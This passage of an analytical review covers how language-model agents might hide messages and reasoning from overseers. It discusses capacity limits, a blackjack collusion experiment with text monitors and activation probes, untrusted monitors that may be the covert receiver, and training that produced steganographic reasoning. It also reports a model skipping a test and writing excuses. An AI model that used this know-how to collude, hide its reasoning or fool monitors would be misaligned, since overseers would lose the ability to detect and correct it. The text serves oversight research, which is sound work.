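The exact relationship depends on the method. For methods that adapt to the image, *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) gives a safe payload proportional to $\sqrt{N}\log N$, where $N$ is the number of pixels. Going from 10,000 pixels to a million then multiplies the payload by 15 rather than 10. According to the same study, the law isn't usable as it stands, because a plain image hides much less than a textured one of the same size. Text probably varies in the same way, since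 a status report written to a template leaves a model fewer free choices than an essay does.

Ker (2017), in *The square root law of steganography*, treats the law as a rule of thumb for imperfect systems. But *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking such results "with a pinch of salt", since under other models of steganography the payload grows in proportion to the size of the cover. The disagreement is largely about which assumptions are realistic. For language models, the most important assumption is how well the sender knows its own normal output.

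### When the sender knows exactly how it writes

The law does not apply to a sender that knows exactly how often it normally writes "large" rather than "big" and uses a perfectly secure code, which leaves that frequency unchanged. A reader who counts words then learns nothing, however long the text, and the amount that can be hidden safely grows in proportion to the text's length. A one-bit message hidden in a single choice between the two words conveys only about 0.31 bits, but a long message spread over many choices can convey close to the full entropy, about 0.81 bits per choice. At that rate, 100 choices would carry about 81 bits and 10,000 about 8,100.

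In *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, Filler, Ker and Fridrich accepted that perfect systems have this advantage but thought nobody was likely to build one for complex covers such as digital media, because neither side knows the cover source perfectly. Language models weaken that argument. People's writing is too unpredictable for perfect security, as Scientific American's *AI Could Smuggle Secret Messages in Memes* explains, but a model generates text from probabilities that a program can read. The program can then use an encrypted message in place of random numbers to pick words according to those probabilities.

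*LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) shows how large a payload can get when a program works with these probabilities. Its method, Calgacus, produces a cover text exactly as long as the hidden text. But a payload that large may not be safe. In *Semantic Length Limits in LLM Based Steganography*, Ghantous ran 2,600 trials of Calgacus and found that the hidden-message length at which it broke down ranged from 20 to 450 tokens, depending only on the cover scenario.

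Shportko argues that every scheme which preserves a text's meaning leaves a trace. The claimed bound is

$$K(M_2) \geq K(M_1) + K(P) - O(\log n),$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that produces a text, $M_1$ is the original text, $M_2$ is the rewritten one, $P$ is the payload and $n$ is the combined length of the two texts. If this held generally, hidden messages would always make a text more complex, and a good enough detector could look for the difference.

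The proof requires that a reader can recover both the payload and the exact original from the rewritten text, which ordinary rewording doesn't allow. If a model would have picked one of several phrasings at random anyway, the payload can determine the choice instead without adding any complexity. Shportko's experiment compares the encoded texts with paraphrases of them rather than with the untouched originals, so it doesn't settle the matter either. A measure of how surprising the wording is fell in 63.3% of the pairs after paraphrasing, but paraphrasing could have that effect for reasons unrelated to the payload.

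A model that only follows a prompt doesn't seem to have the control that a perfect scheme requires. Software outside the model draws each word from the model's probabilities, and the model can't normally see those probabilities or replace the draw. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested how well 11 models could produce random numbers from 15 distributions. When each number came from a separate request, ten of the models failed the statistical tests for every distribution. When the models produced 1,000 numbers in one response, the median pass rate was only 7%.

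In *Failure to Mix* (2025), five models gave answers that were too regular. Batches of ten usually contained exactly one "1", which would happen only about 39% of the time in random draws averaging one "1" in ten. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work in which models understood probabilities but also struggled to sample from them. Researchers specified the distributions in all of these tests, and a model might be better at imitating its own habits. Still, a model that can't keep to a simple stated frequency is unlikely to preserve thousands of unstated ones while also encoding a message.

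Prompted models without tools are therefore probably subject to something like the square-root law, but tools can change this. Pang and Bai note in *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* that provably secure methods often need the model's explicit probabilities, but their own method needs only an interface that accepts a seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* found that agents with suitable tools can build such systems themselves, so their main difficulty is agreeing on one. Before applying the law to an agent, a developer should check whether the agent can run code and call another model.

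### One hundred messages

Games usually score one message at a time, but deployed agents may exchange hundreds. Repeated exchanges help the sender and receiver settle on a code. Ding and colleagues gave two copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash a shared key and had one send the other an encrypted number between 1 and 32. The copies didn't discuss a method and learned only whether each attempt had worked. Their success rate rose from about 50% in the first round to 95% after 20 rounds.

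Repetition also gives the overseer more chances. Suppose that it flags 5% of message-carrying texts. If each flag is independent of the others, the chance that 100 messages all get through is

$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006,$$

or about 0.6%. An overseer that looks almost useless in a single trial would then nearly always catch a pair that keeps talking.

The same 5% detection rate could also come from an overseer that catches one scheme in 20 every time and always misses the other 19. If a pair picks one of the 20 schemes at random and keeps using it, there is a 95% chance that all 100 of its messages get through. A game that tests one message per scheme would give both overseers the same score, although this overseer is about 160 times more likely than the other to miss the whole conversation.

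Tailor and colleagues' results suggest that blind spots of this kind are common, at least for simple programs. The procedures they later added to their checking program accounted for 636 of the 2,140 messages that Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered, but only seven of Claude Haiku 4.5's 1,411 and four of GPT-5.4-mini's 1,270. The original program's identifiable misses were concentrated in Gemini's texts, and running that program again on the same texts would have found nothing new. A language model that reads for suspicious wording may have fewer blind spots, but copies of it probably share the ones it has.

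An experimenter can find out which situation applies by having each pair send many messages with the same scheme and recording how often the overseer misses all of them. Storing the messages also helps, because if the overseer can't detect a scheme, a developer who later discovers it can search the old messages and find the whole conversation at once.

Counting flags works only if the overseer flags innocent texts less often than message-carrying ones. Suppose it flags 5% of innocent texts and 10% of message-carrying ones. After 100 messages, a colluding agent would have about ten flags and an honest one about five, but an honest agent would reach ten by chance about 3% of the time. After 1,000 messages, the expected counts are 100 and 50, a gap of about seven standard deviations. A weak overseer can therefore become a strong one by keeping a record for each agent. It gains much less from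 the extra text if it judges each message separately.

Longer text also helps an overseer that alters messages. *A square-root law for active wardens* (Li and Craver, 2011) shows that when the two sides have no secret key, the number of changes the overseer needs to make to break the channel grows no faster than the square root of the cover's length. If ten well-placed changes are enough in a cover with 100 places, about 100 are enough in one with 10,000, so the share of the text it must alter falls from 10% to 1%. Spreading a message thinly makes it harder to notice, but it also makes the message easier to destroy unless a key hides its location.

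### Cover material in the laboratory and in use

All of these estimates depend on what normal text looks like, which may differ between a game and a deployment. Research on hiding messages in images met the same problem earlier. In *Moving Steganography and Steganalysis from the Laboratory into the Real World*, Ker and colleagues (2013) wrote that most published results in their field, including their own, applied only "in laboratory conditions". One reason is mismatched cover material. A detector that has learned what innocent photographs look like from one set of cameras can make many more mistakes on photographs from another, because it mistakes the marks of an unfamiliar camera for signs of a hidden message.

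This lesson carries over to language models. Ding and colleagues' covers were summaries of a novel, Shportko's were sentences from a science-fiction book, and Tailor and colleagues' were answers to requests from a public collection of conversations with an assistant. Deployed agents write code reviews, logs and progress reports. To suggest the colour red, Shportko's encoder changed "months of effort" to "months of bloodshed and effort" in a sentence about finishing a project. That might pass in a war story, but it would look very odd in a progress report. An overseer tuned on novels could easily miss the change, and one tuned on progress reports might raise constant false alarms on fiction.

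Developers can run a model a thousand times on the same request to see how it normally answers, whereas image researchers usually can't get a thousand more photographs of the same scene from an unknown camera. The reruns have to include the same documents and earlier messages, and the developer has to repeat them after every update to the model. They fail as a baseline if the model hides something in them too.

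A mismatch in style can also expose the sender. If an agent generates its cover text with a small public model, the text may be impossible to distinguish from that model's ordinary output. But the overseer expects the agent's own style, and a sudden change may give the agent away even if nobody can show that the text contains a message.

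## What the overseer can see, and whether it can be trusted

An overseer can notice a sudden change of style only if it has the agent's earlier work to compare with. In most games it has a single text, one chance to judge it, and a prompt telling it to look for a hidden message. A company that deploys agents can keep everything they write and log the tools they used and the results they got. If it runs the models itself, it can also record their activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. But it has to find a few suspicious messages among a great many ordinary ones, and it may not be able to trust the model that reads them.

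### One text or a whole record

Records of what agents did can expose a message that nobody could spot in the text. If one agent's decisions keep tracking facts that only another agent knew, information must have passed between them. Tool records also help when the receiver has to do visible work to decode a message, as the models did when they measured objects in images. They help much less when the receiver can understand the message by reading it.

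An overseer that judges only results, though, would miss failed attempts to collude that it could have seen in the agents' messages. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates in Cooperative AI* describes "collusion on paper", in which agents plan in writing to collude but then choose actions that aren't collusive.

If logs are stored, the sender also has to hide the message from anyone who reads them later. Those readers may have a better model or a tip about which agents to examine, as the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had. Later detection helps little, though, if the message has already triggered something irreversible.

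Other differences help the sender. A deployed overseer may see only some of the agents. Agents with tools can also hide information outside their messages, for example in the timing of their actions. The number of possible conspiracies also grows quickly with the number of agents. Counting only pairs, there are six among four agents and 499,500 among 1,000.

### A monitor at the blackjack table

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) tests an overseer that watches a group of agents over a whole session. Four agents play blackjack and chat at the table, and the researchers instruct two of them to cooperate secretly. One, the counter, learns before each hand whether the remaining cards favour the players, and has to pass this on through small talk. The other, the big player, adjusts its bets accordingly.

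Before each session, the two colluding players meet in a private channel and invent a new code. In one session, a question meant unfavourable cards, a flat statement meant neutral cards, and an enthusiastic remark meant favourable cards. A signal with three possible values carries at most 1.6 bits, or just under 13 bits over a session's eight hands. The researchers ran 20 sessions with a colluding pair and 20 in which all four players were honest.

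The researchers used a language model to check the table talk for anything suspicious. The table shows how the result changed with the choice of model and what they told it.

| Monitor | Help given to the monitor | Colluding sessions flagged | Honest sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen3-32B | Description of card counting | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen3-32B | Description and examples of card counting | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
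| Gemma-4 31B | None | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description of card counting | 19 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Examples of collusion in committee meetings | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description and examples of card counting | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Without help, none of the three models could tell the two kinds of session apart. Qwen3-32B flagged almost nothing, and the other two flagged almost everything. But the last row shows that the text did contain enough evidence. Rose and colleagues object that the monitor in that row had to know in advance what kind of collusion to expect, which is a fair point about deployment. The experiment therefore shows that a monitor without the right examples is likely to miss the codes, not that they are undetectable in text.

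The bets were also evidence. The big player's bets correlated with the count at 0.42 on average, while the correlations for all other groups of players were close to zero. A single session has too few hands for the correlation to prove much, and it was negative in three of the 20 sessions. But if one pair had played all 20, an average of 0.42 would be more than four standard errors above zero. An overseer that kept the records could then have suspected the pair without understanding the code.

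Rose and colleagues kept the sessions with weak correlations because the pair had still tried to use its code. Their detection scores therefore measure how well an overseer can spot an attempt, whereas end-to-end recovery measures whether the message arrived. The detection scores are arguably more useful, because a developer probably wants to know about failed attempts too.

### What the activations added

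Reading messages can't be enough if the sender uses a perfectly secure code. *Secret Collusion*, a post about the study by Motwani and colleagues, makes this point about monitoring communications in general. Rose and colleagues therefore also used a probe, a simple classifier that scores each player based on its model's activations.

The researchers trained the probe on a different task. Four agents sat on a committee, and two had instructions to steer the vote towards a particular option without revealing that they were working together. The probe learned to distinguish the colluders' activations from those of the honest members. The researchers then applied it to the blackjack sessions without retraining, and tried five ways of combining the evidence from all four players.

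The table gives the AUC for each model. The last column covers six other kinds of task, such as slipping a flaw past code reviewers or slanting a news story. GPT-OSS-20B produced usable results on only three of them.

| Model playing | Blackjack, best method | Blackjack, worst method | Other tasks, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
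| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

The first column is the headline result, but it somewhat overstates how well an operator would do, because the researchers could see which method had worked best and an operator has to choose one beforehand. For GPT-OSS-20B, only a method that measures how similar the players' activations are came close to a perfect score. On the other tasks, the same method scored 0.48 with Qwen3-32B, which is no better than guessing.

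In the paper, the single highest score at the table was enough to separate the sessions almost perfectly for three of the four models, with an AUC of at least 0.98. Mediafax's *Studiu Oxford* says detection required monitoring both colluding agents, which is stricter than these results support. The overseer would still have to read every player's activations, because it wouldn't know in advance which player's to look at.

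The probe may be detecting the secret instruction in the colluders' prompts, which the honest players didn't have, rather than the act of hiding a message. Rose and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by varying the scenarios and giving all the agents the same final request. They also trained a second probe to tell two random groups of honest agents apart, and it failed, as it should. But none of those agents had been asked to deceive anyone, so this check can't rule out that the first probe mainly detects the secret instruction.

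In deployment, the worrying case is collusion that nobody asked for. Rose and colleagues tested a case where two agents had to approve or reject each other's work, but a bug stopped them from sending enough of it to be checked properly. The researchers classed at least one agent as colluding in 229 of 480 rounds. Three of the five detection methods did no better than chance, and the best had an AUC of 0.73. The written record was even less informative, since the agents put their coordination into words in only two of the 229 rounds. Rose and colleagues don't know whether the agents colluded deliberately or just judged badly, and if they judged badly, there may have been no intention for a probe to find.

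Except in blackjack, colluders were harder to detect in larger groups. The AUC from looking for the highest score fell from 0.84 with two colluders among four copies of Qwen3-32B to 0.51 with two among eight. Detection in blackjack stayed nearly perfect in the larger groups, perhaps because continually encoding and decoding signals affects a model's activations more than arguing for a bad option does.

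Agents might also behave differently if they know someone is reading their activations. When Rose and colleagues told the agents they were being evaluated, most methods became slightly less accurate. The researchers also cite a later study in which probes still ranked colluding groups above honest ones but could miss many more of the colluding groups at a fixed threshold. Good ranking alone isn't much use, because an operator needs a threshold to decide when to act.

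### When the overseer sees only behaviour

A company that runs all its own agents can realistically access their activations, but this is unrealistic when agents from several companies meet on a shared marketplace, because companies don't normally let others inspect their models. Ghanem (2026) designed a study for the marketplace case in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*. The overseer knows the task and sees some of the agents' messages, tool calls and timing, but not their weights, activations or private prompts.

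The proposed tasks are bidding for contracts, reviewing one another's submissions and reviewing code. Colluding agents need to convey only one to three bits per round, such as which of them should win the next contract. They know how the detector works and keep changing their signalling code to lower the detector's score while still getting enough information through. This would be a considerably harder test than most games, which test an overseer against a fixed signalling code.

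The detector combines five kinds of evidence: unusual wording, timing, patterns of tool use, links between what agents write and what happens next, and whether results depend on which agent is which. Ghanem plans to compare it with a language model that reads the transcripts, two existing methods of detecting collusion, a search for odd patterns of interaction, and paraphrasing. A probe with access to activations would show how much the overseer loses without that access.

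None of this has produced a finding yet. Ghanem labels all the numbers in the results tables as placeholders, so they are not evidence that the detector works.

Some of its assumptions also look doubtful. Ghanem expects almost no statistical link between honest agents' messages and the outcome, but an honest supplier that offers a low price is more likely to win the contract. Ghanem also treats honest agents as interchangeable, although some suppliers are cheaper than others. The detector would correct for this by learning normal behaviour from honest runs. That works only if those runs resemble the real market, and an overseer on a shared marketplace may have no way to get a sample it knows to be honest.

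The study's theoretical part doesn't depend on the missing results. Let $\epsilon$ measure how much logs with hidden messages differ statistically from innocent ones, and let $f$ be the share of innocent logs that the overseer flags. The share of message-carrying logs it can catch is then at most

$$f + \sqrt{\epsilon/2}.$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.005 and the overseer flags 1% of innocent logs, it can catch at most 6% of logs that contain hidden messages. This limit applies to every method that sees only the log, including a language model with excellent instructions.

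Longer logs raise the maximum detection rate. If each of 100 independent messages contributes a difference of 0.005, the total is 0.5 and the overseer could catch at most 51%. If it sees only a quarter of those messages, the maximum falls to 26%. A single text may therefore give an overseer almost no evidence even when the complete log would be fairly revealing.

Ghanem concludes that, for any given false-alarm rate, an overseer has no realistic chance of detecting covert communication below a certain rate. Ghanem also states that giving agents tools lowers this threshold, but by the study's own reasoning tools should raise it, because they offer more places to hide information and so let agents send more before detection becomes realistic.

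### Ten messages in a million

Ghanem wants the detector to flag only 1% or 0.1% of innocent cases. Even these rates can overwhelm an overseer if covert messages are rare. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of texts carry a message, and that the overseer flags a share $h$ of these and a share $f$ of innocent texts. The share of its alerts that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi)f}.$$

Suppose an overseer flags 90% of texts that carry a hidden message and 1% of texts that don't. In a game where half the texts carry a message, about 99% of its alerts are correct. If deployed agents write a million texts and only ten carry a message, the same overseer flags nine of the ten, along with about 10,000 texts without one, so only about 0.09% of its alerts are correct. An investigator who checked 100 of those alerts at random would have roughly a 9% chance of finding even one real message.

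Cutting false alarms to 0.1% would raise the share of correct alerts to about 0.9%. For half the alerts to be correct, the overseer could flag only about nine innocent texts in a million. A small experiment can't show that an overseer is this reliable. An overseer that wrongly flags 14% of honest blackjack sessions on average would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 20 of them. An experimenter would need about 300,000 innocent texts without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000.

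The AUC doesn't show this problem because it covers every threshold, including ones useless in practice. At a 1% false-alarm rate, Rose and colleagues' best method for Llama-3.1-70B caught 38% of the collusion on the six tasks other than blackjack. If one session in 1,000 involved such collusion, fewer than 4% of that method's alerts would be correct.

A second check can make alerts considerably more reliable. If another overseer with the same hit and false-alarm rates reads only the flagged texts, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, about 7.5% of the remaining alerts are correct. After a third such check, about 88% are correct, and they still include roughly seven of the ten messages. But a copy of the first overseer would probably repeat its mistakes. A check that uses different evidence, such as tool records or activations, is more likely to be independent.

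The overseer could also combine weak evidence from many messages by judging pairs of agents instead of individual texts. The base-rate problem would remain, because 1,000 agents form about 500,000 pairs, and flagging 1% of innocent pairs would produce about 5,000 false leads.

How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after an alert. If the system rewords a flagged message before delivering it, 10,000 false alarms in a million texts mean that 1% of the traffic gets reworded, which many companies could accept. If every alert shuts down an agent and calls in an investigator, the same overseer is unusable. Game scores don't include the consequences of errors, so they can't show whether an overseer is usable in a given deployment.

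### When the monitor is the receiver

All these calculations assume that the overseer reports what it finds. In untrusted monitoring it might not, because it may be the intended receiver of the hidden messages. Qwen3-32B, one of the models that played blackjack, also served as a monitor and flagged one colluding session in 20. In the experiment, the obvious explanation is that it didn't notice the others. But a developer who saw the same record from an untrusted monitor couldn't tell whether it had missed the messages or kept quiet about them. Asking the monitor to name the hidden message wouldn't settle this, since a colluding monitor could say there wasn't one.

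A monitor that can recognize harmful work but aims to let it proceed could approve it without any signal from the model that wrote it. Two copies of a model with the same aims might do this, and a hidden-message game would not detect it because they would exchange no messages.

A signal becomes useful when the monitor has to choose which faults to approve. Suppose the developer sometimes plants faulty work to see whether the monitor reports it. A monitor that approved every fault would soon be caught, so it needs a signal that the other model made a particular fault deliberately. The signal has to be rare enough that planted faults seldom contain it by accident.

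Suppose also that an honest monitor misses 10% of planted faults. A colluding monitor that responds to a one-bit signal would also approve half of the remaining faults by accident, for a total of 55%. A developer would probably notice this after ten or so tests. With a five-bit signal, accidental matches fall to one in 32, and the monitor approves about 13% of planted faults. The developer would need several hundred planted faults to distinguish that reliably from an honest 10%. So one bit may be too few when the developer tests the monitor, but a handful is enough, and a model can fit that many into a couple of sentences. A game that requires a whole phrase therefore tests for a much longer message than collusion needs.

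As Ghanem notes, research on supervising untrusted models usually assumes that the supervising components can be trusted. A test of untrusted monitoring has to drop this assumption for the monitor and add a fourth role, a trusted overseer that sees both the work and the monitor's verdict. This could be a person, or a weaker model that the developer has good reason to trust. Let $m$ be the chance that an honest monitor misses harmful work, $q$ the chance that the monitor lets through work it would otherwise have reported because it colludes, and $c$ the chance that the trusted overseer catches what the monitor approves. Harmful work then gets through with probability

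$$\left[m + (1-m)q\right](1-c).$$

In an invented example, an honest monitor misses 10% of harmful work ($m = 0.1$), and the trusted overseer catches 5% of the harmful work the monitor passes ($c = 0.05$). About 10% of harmful work gets through if the monitor is honest, but 78% does if the probability that it colludes, $q$, is 0.8. At that level of $q$, reducing the monitor's honest miss rate to 1% lowers the figure only to 76%. Raising the overseer's catch rate to 50% instead lowers it to 41%. A monitor's detection score in an ordinary game is therefore a very poor measure of safety if the monitor might collude.

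The test should measure $q$ through the monitor's verdicts. An experimenter can give the monitor the same harmful work with and without a signal and compare how often it approves each version. The trusted overseer's score should count only cases in which the monitor approved harmful work, since those are the cases where the overseer is needed. If the experimenter instructs the monitor to collude, the comparison measures only the monitor's ability to collude.

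A trusted overseer that is weaker than the other two models will often miss the signal, as Qwen3-32B did in the blackjack game even after reading examples. The developer has one advantage, because it usually runs both models and can read their activations. But Rose and colleagues probed the players, not the monitor, so their results don't show whether a probe can identify a monitor that detects something and deliberately doesn't report it.

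The trusted overseer can also ignore the signal and check the work itself. If it rechecks a random 5% of approvals and recognises every fault, it has about a 92% chance of catching a pair that gets 50 pieces of harmful work approved, but only a 5% chance of catching a pair that needs only one approved.

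## Whether hiding a message predicts hiding reasoning

Even an honest overseer can fail if the model it watches hides its reasoning. A monitor that reads a chain of thought relies on the model needing that text to think. A model does a limited amount of computation before it writes each token, so on longer problems it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. If making a plan would require writing down intermediate results and the chain of thought contains no trace of the plan, a developer can infer that the model didn't make it. Schulz and colleagues point out that this inference fails if the model can reason steganographically.

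Hiding reasoning requires more than hiding a message the model already knows. At each step, the model has to read its last hidden note, work out what comes next, hide the result, and still write something that fits the visible topic.

### Four behaviours that are easy to confuse

| Behaviour | What the model writes | Does it compute with the text? | Does the text look innocent? |
|---|---|---|---|
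| Steganographic messaging | Ordinary text carrying information the model already has | No | Yes |
| Encoded reasoning | Its working, in a format people can't read | Yes | No |
| Steganographic reasoning | Its working, inside text about something else | Yes | Yes |
| Unfaithful reasoning | A readable account that doesn't match how it reached its answer | Not in the way it appears to | Usually |

Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model to reason in a simple letter-substitution cipher and answer in plain English. The reasoning was visibly in code, and Fang and Marks recovered much of it without using the cipher, because the model's activations still indicated the English word it was about to write. But they had trained the model on enciphered copies of its own English reasoning, so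 a code that developed during reinforcement learning might be harder to recover this way.

In a post about *NEST*, its author, Artem Karpov, argues that researchers have applied the word "steganographic" too broadly. In one of his examples, a model assessing loan applications learned to discuss an English applicant in a more negative or questioning tone, which got past a monitor although every word was readable. In another, a model decided to skip a test and then wrote plausible excuses for doing so. Rewording the text helps distinguish steganographic reasoning from such excuses. It should usually disrupt steganographic reasoning, because the model needs the hidden notes, but an excuse written after the decision can change without affecting the decision.

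### A calculation hidden in an ordinary answer

Schulz and colleagues gave models an everyday request, a hidden calculation, and a rule for recording each intermediate result in the formatting of the answer. The prompt supplied these results in the messaging task, but the model had to compute them itself in the steganographic reasoning task. The encoded reasoning task had no everyday request, and the model wrote its working as a line of unrelated code words.

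One calculation was a running total that resets to zero when it reaches two, or three in another version. Language models can work out such totals without writing down the intermediate values, so a correct answer doesn't prove that a model used its notes. The researchers therefore added a shell game with a ball under one of five cups, numbered 0 to 4. One move shifts every cup up a place, and the last cup moves to the front. The other swaps cup 0 with cup 1 and cup 3 with cup 4.

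The order of the moves changes where the ball ends up. A ball that starts at 0 ends at 0 if the shift comes first, but at 2 if the swap comes first. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a model of fixed size can track the ball internally for only a limited number of moves, after which it has to write down the ball's position.

The researchers compared hidden reasoning with two baselines, an immediate answer and an answer after open reasoning. Hidden notes are useful only if they make the model more accurate than answering immediately does.

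The monitor, GPT-5-mini, received the visible request and the answer, but not the rule. In checks, it gave 94–99% of ordinary answers a suspicion score of 3 out of 10 or lower, which counted as covert. When the values were pasted openly into the text, at most 4% of answers scored that low, except in the least obvious version, where 15% did. A monitor given the rule could have read most of these codes directly, so a covert score doesn't mean the code was secure.

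### What prompting and training achieved

The researchers prompted eight models with rules that could apply to any text, giving two worked examples for each rule. Almost no combination of model and rule produced hidden reasoning that was both accurate and covert. The models usually recorded the first few values correctly and guessed the rest. When the prompt supplied the values, accuracy stayed near 100% throughout. Schulz and colleagues infer that the models computed the first few values internally and then wrote them down, which is hiding a message rather than using hidden text to reason. In the shell game, no model did better with hidden notes than when it answered immediately.

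Reinforcement learning produced the same gap. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned encoded reasoning almost at once and messaging within about 100 steps. Its steganographic reasoning was still at 69% encoding accuracy after 760 steps. That is less impressive than it sounds, because there were only five values and each was 0 or 1. A model that got the first two right and guessed the other three would average

$$\frac{1 + 1 + 3 \times 0.5}{5} = 70\%.$$

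The model's accuracy at each position fits this explanation, since it always got the first value right and was close to chance from the third value onward. It did no better when it designed its own code. Messaging reached 99% accuracy within 140 steps, but steganographic reasoning stayed between 54% and 59%, where guessing would give 50%.

Supervised fine-tuning was more successful. The table shows how many training steps each model needed to reach 95% accuracy.

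| Model | Running total: messaging | Running total: reasoning | Shell game: messaging | Shell game: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not within 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not within 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not within 21,000 | 1,900 | Not within 19,000 |
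| Inkling | 1,000 | Not within 2,000 | – | – |

Every model learned to hide supplied values, but steganographic reasoning succeeded in only six of the 11 combinations of model and task. Where it succeeded, it took 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps as hiding supplied values. Some of the failures may reflect too little training, since the researchers gave only twice as many steps as hiding supplied values had needed to Inkling and, in the shell game, to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

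Skill at messaging doesn't even predict which model will learn to hide reasoning first. On the running total, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned messaging fastest but was the slowest of the three models that learned to reason covertly. Inkling-Small took more than twice as long as Qwen to learn messaging but less than a third as long to learn hidden reasoning.

The ability can also appear suddenly. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B didn't complete any hidden running totals correctly until step 4,300, and it still got fewer than 10% right at about step 9,500. Roughly 900 steps later, it got more than 90% right. A developer who tested only for complete hidden calculations would have had very little warning, though accuracy on individual values had been rising slowly for some time.

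Schulz and colleagues tested whether the successful models used their hidden notes by changing one value partway through and letting the model continue. In Qwen's running total, between 2.5% and 45% of the later values followed the error when the changed value was one of the first four, compared with 80–95% when it came later. Qwen could apparently recompute about three or four steps internally, but depended on its notes after that. Nemotron-3-Super used its notes less consistently, and its later values returned to the correct total more often than they followed the error. A model can therefore encode a calculation accurately without doing all of it through the text.

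### Why the packing puzzle was easier

Hidden reasoning was much easier when the visible task was a packing puzzle. The model had to try 24 random selections of items, check each against a weight limit and report the most valuable one that fitted. Its hidden task was to track a single bit through 24 instructions, using its choice of items as notes.

GPT-5.5 gave the correct final bit 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it answered immediately (guessing would give 50%). It was the only one of nine models to succeed with prompting alone. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned a nine-step version of the task through reinforcement learning in about 20 training steps.

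In that training run, the researchers rewarded each correctly hidden value, which no ordinary training process would do. They then repeated the run but rewarded only the final answer, and reduced the reward if the monitor was suspicious. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B stayed close to chance, but the larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B reached 100% by step 30. The larger model also learned to record every intermediate value, although this earned no direct reward.

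This is the closest the study comes to showing that ordinary training could produce hidden reasoning, but the prompt still supplied the code, and the text wasn't very well hidden. The monitor's average suspicion score was 5.2, above the covert threshold of 3, and had fallen only to about 4 when training stopped after 40 steps.

Schulz and colleagues hypothesize that the puzzle is easier because the item choices that carry the hidden notes serve no other purpose, so the model can concentrate on the hidden calculation. In an ordinary answer, it also has to write something relevant while it decodes, computes and encodes. They haven't tested this explanation directly.

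If they are right, whether a result transfers depends heavily on the visible task. A model that can't hide reasoning in an essay might still manage it in a long coding session, where variable names are often arbitrary. But the puzzle doesn't show that such a model could hide a complicated plan. In the puzzle, the model had to remember only one bit at a time, while a plan to get around security controls would involve many facts that depend on one another.

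A developer could adapt the error test to real work by renaming some variables partway through a task and letting the agent continue. If the agent then did much worse at something unrelated to the names, it may have been using the original names as notes.

### Hidden reasoning compared with full stops

Karpov's results in *NEST* also suggest that prompted models can't hide reasoning in ordinary prose. The study covers 34 models and five datasets, but only five models took the reasoning tests. They had to answer an unrelated question while solving arithmetic problems, equations or mazes, and record their working in the first letters of sentences. Karpov selected problems that each model solved when it reasoned openly but failed when it answered immediately.

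He also had the models write 400 full stops before answering, which gives a model more opportunity to compute but no obvious way to store notes. A hidden solution counted as a success only if the answer was right, the monitor missed the hidden reasoning, and the model failed the same problem both when it answered immediately and when it wrote full stops. The success rate never exceeded 11% across the 18 combinations of model and task, and was zero in most.

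Across the five models, there were 25 problems that a model solved using hidden notes but not using full stops as filler, and 211 that a model solved using the full stops but not the hidden notes. The hidden notes therefore gave the models no advantage over meaningless filler. The monitor also caught most of the models that solved the problems.

The comparison with full stops also raises a doubt about whether the problems required written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems with full stops that it failed with hidden reasoning, and the reverse never happened. It took 150 problems, 50 in each of three tasks, so it solved at least 85% of them without any readable working. Many of the problems evidently didn't require written reasoning, at least for this model. The test is still good evidence that the models gained nothing from the code, but it is weaker evidence about problems they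 could solve only by writing out their reasoning.

All 34 models took a simpler test in which they had to hide a sequence of numbers defined by a start, an end and a step size. Claude Opus 4.5 got 92% of the numbers right when the sequence had four digits in total, 79% when it had eight and 29% when it had 16. When each number had only one digit, Opus 4.5 hid all eight-digit sequences perfectly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged about 1% of its texts.

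Whether this counts as reasoning is debatable. In his earlier post, Karpov argued that the model has to read back the last number, add the step and encode the result. But a model can also work out the whole sequence from the instructions without reading anything back, and the later paper treats counting mainly as a test of encoding. Karpov describes counting as a minimum requirement, since a model that can't hide a known sequence won't be able to hide one it has to compute. Failure is therefore more informative than success, but only about the code tested. Claude Opus 4.7 refused even the initial encoding test, so the results don't measure its ability.

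### An apparent success that did not hold up

In the reasoning half of their study, Zolkowski and colleagues found what looked like an early sign of hidden reasoning. GPT-4.5 had to track whether an agent faced north or south through a series of moves while answering an unrelated question. According to Schulz and colleagues, it was right 72.1% of the time with no encoding, 75.6% when the prompt told it to encode the directions in the first letters of sentences, and 75.5% when it had to encode them in word counts.

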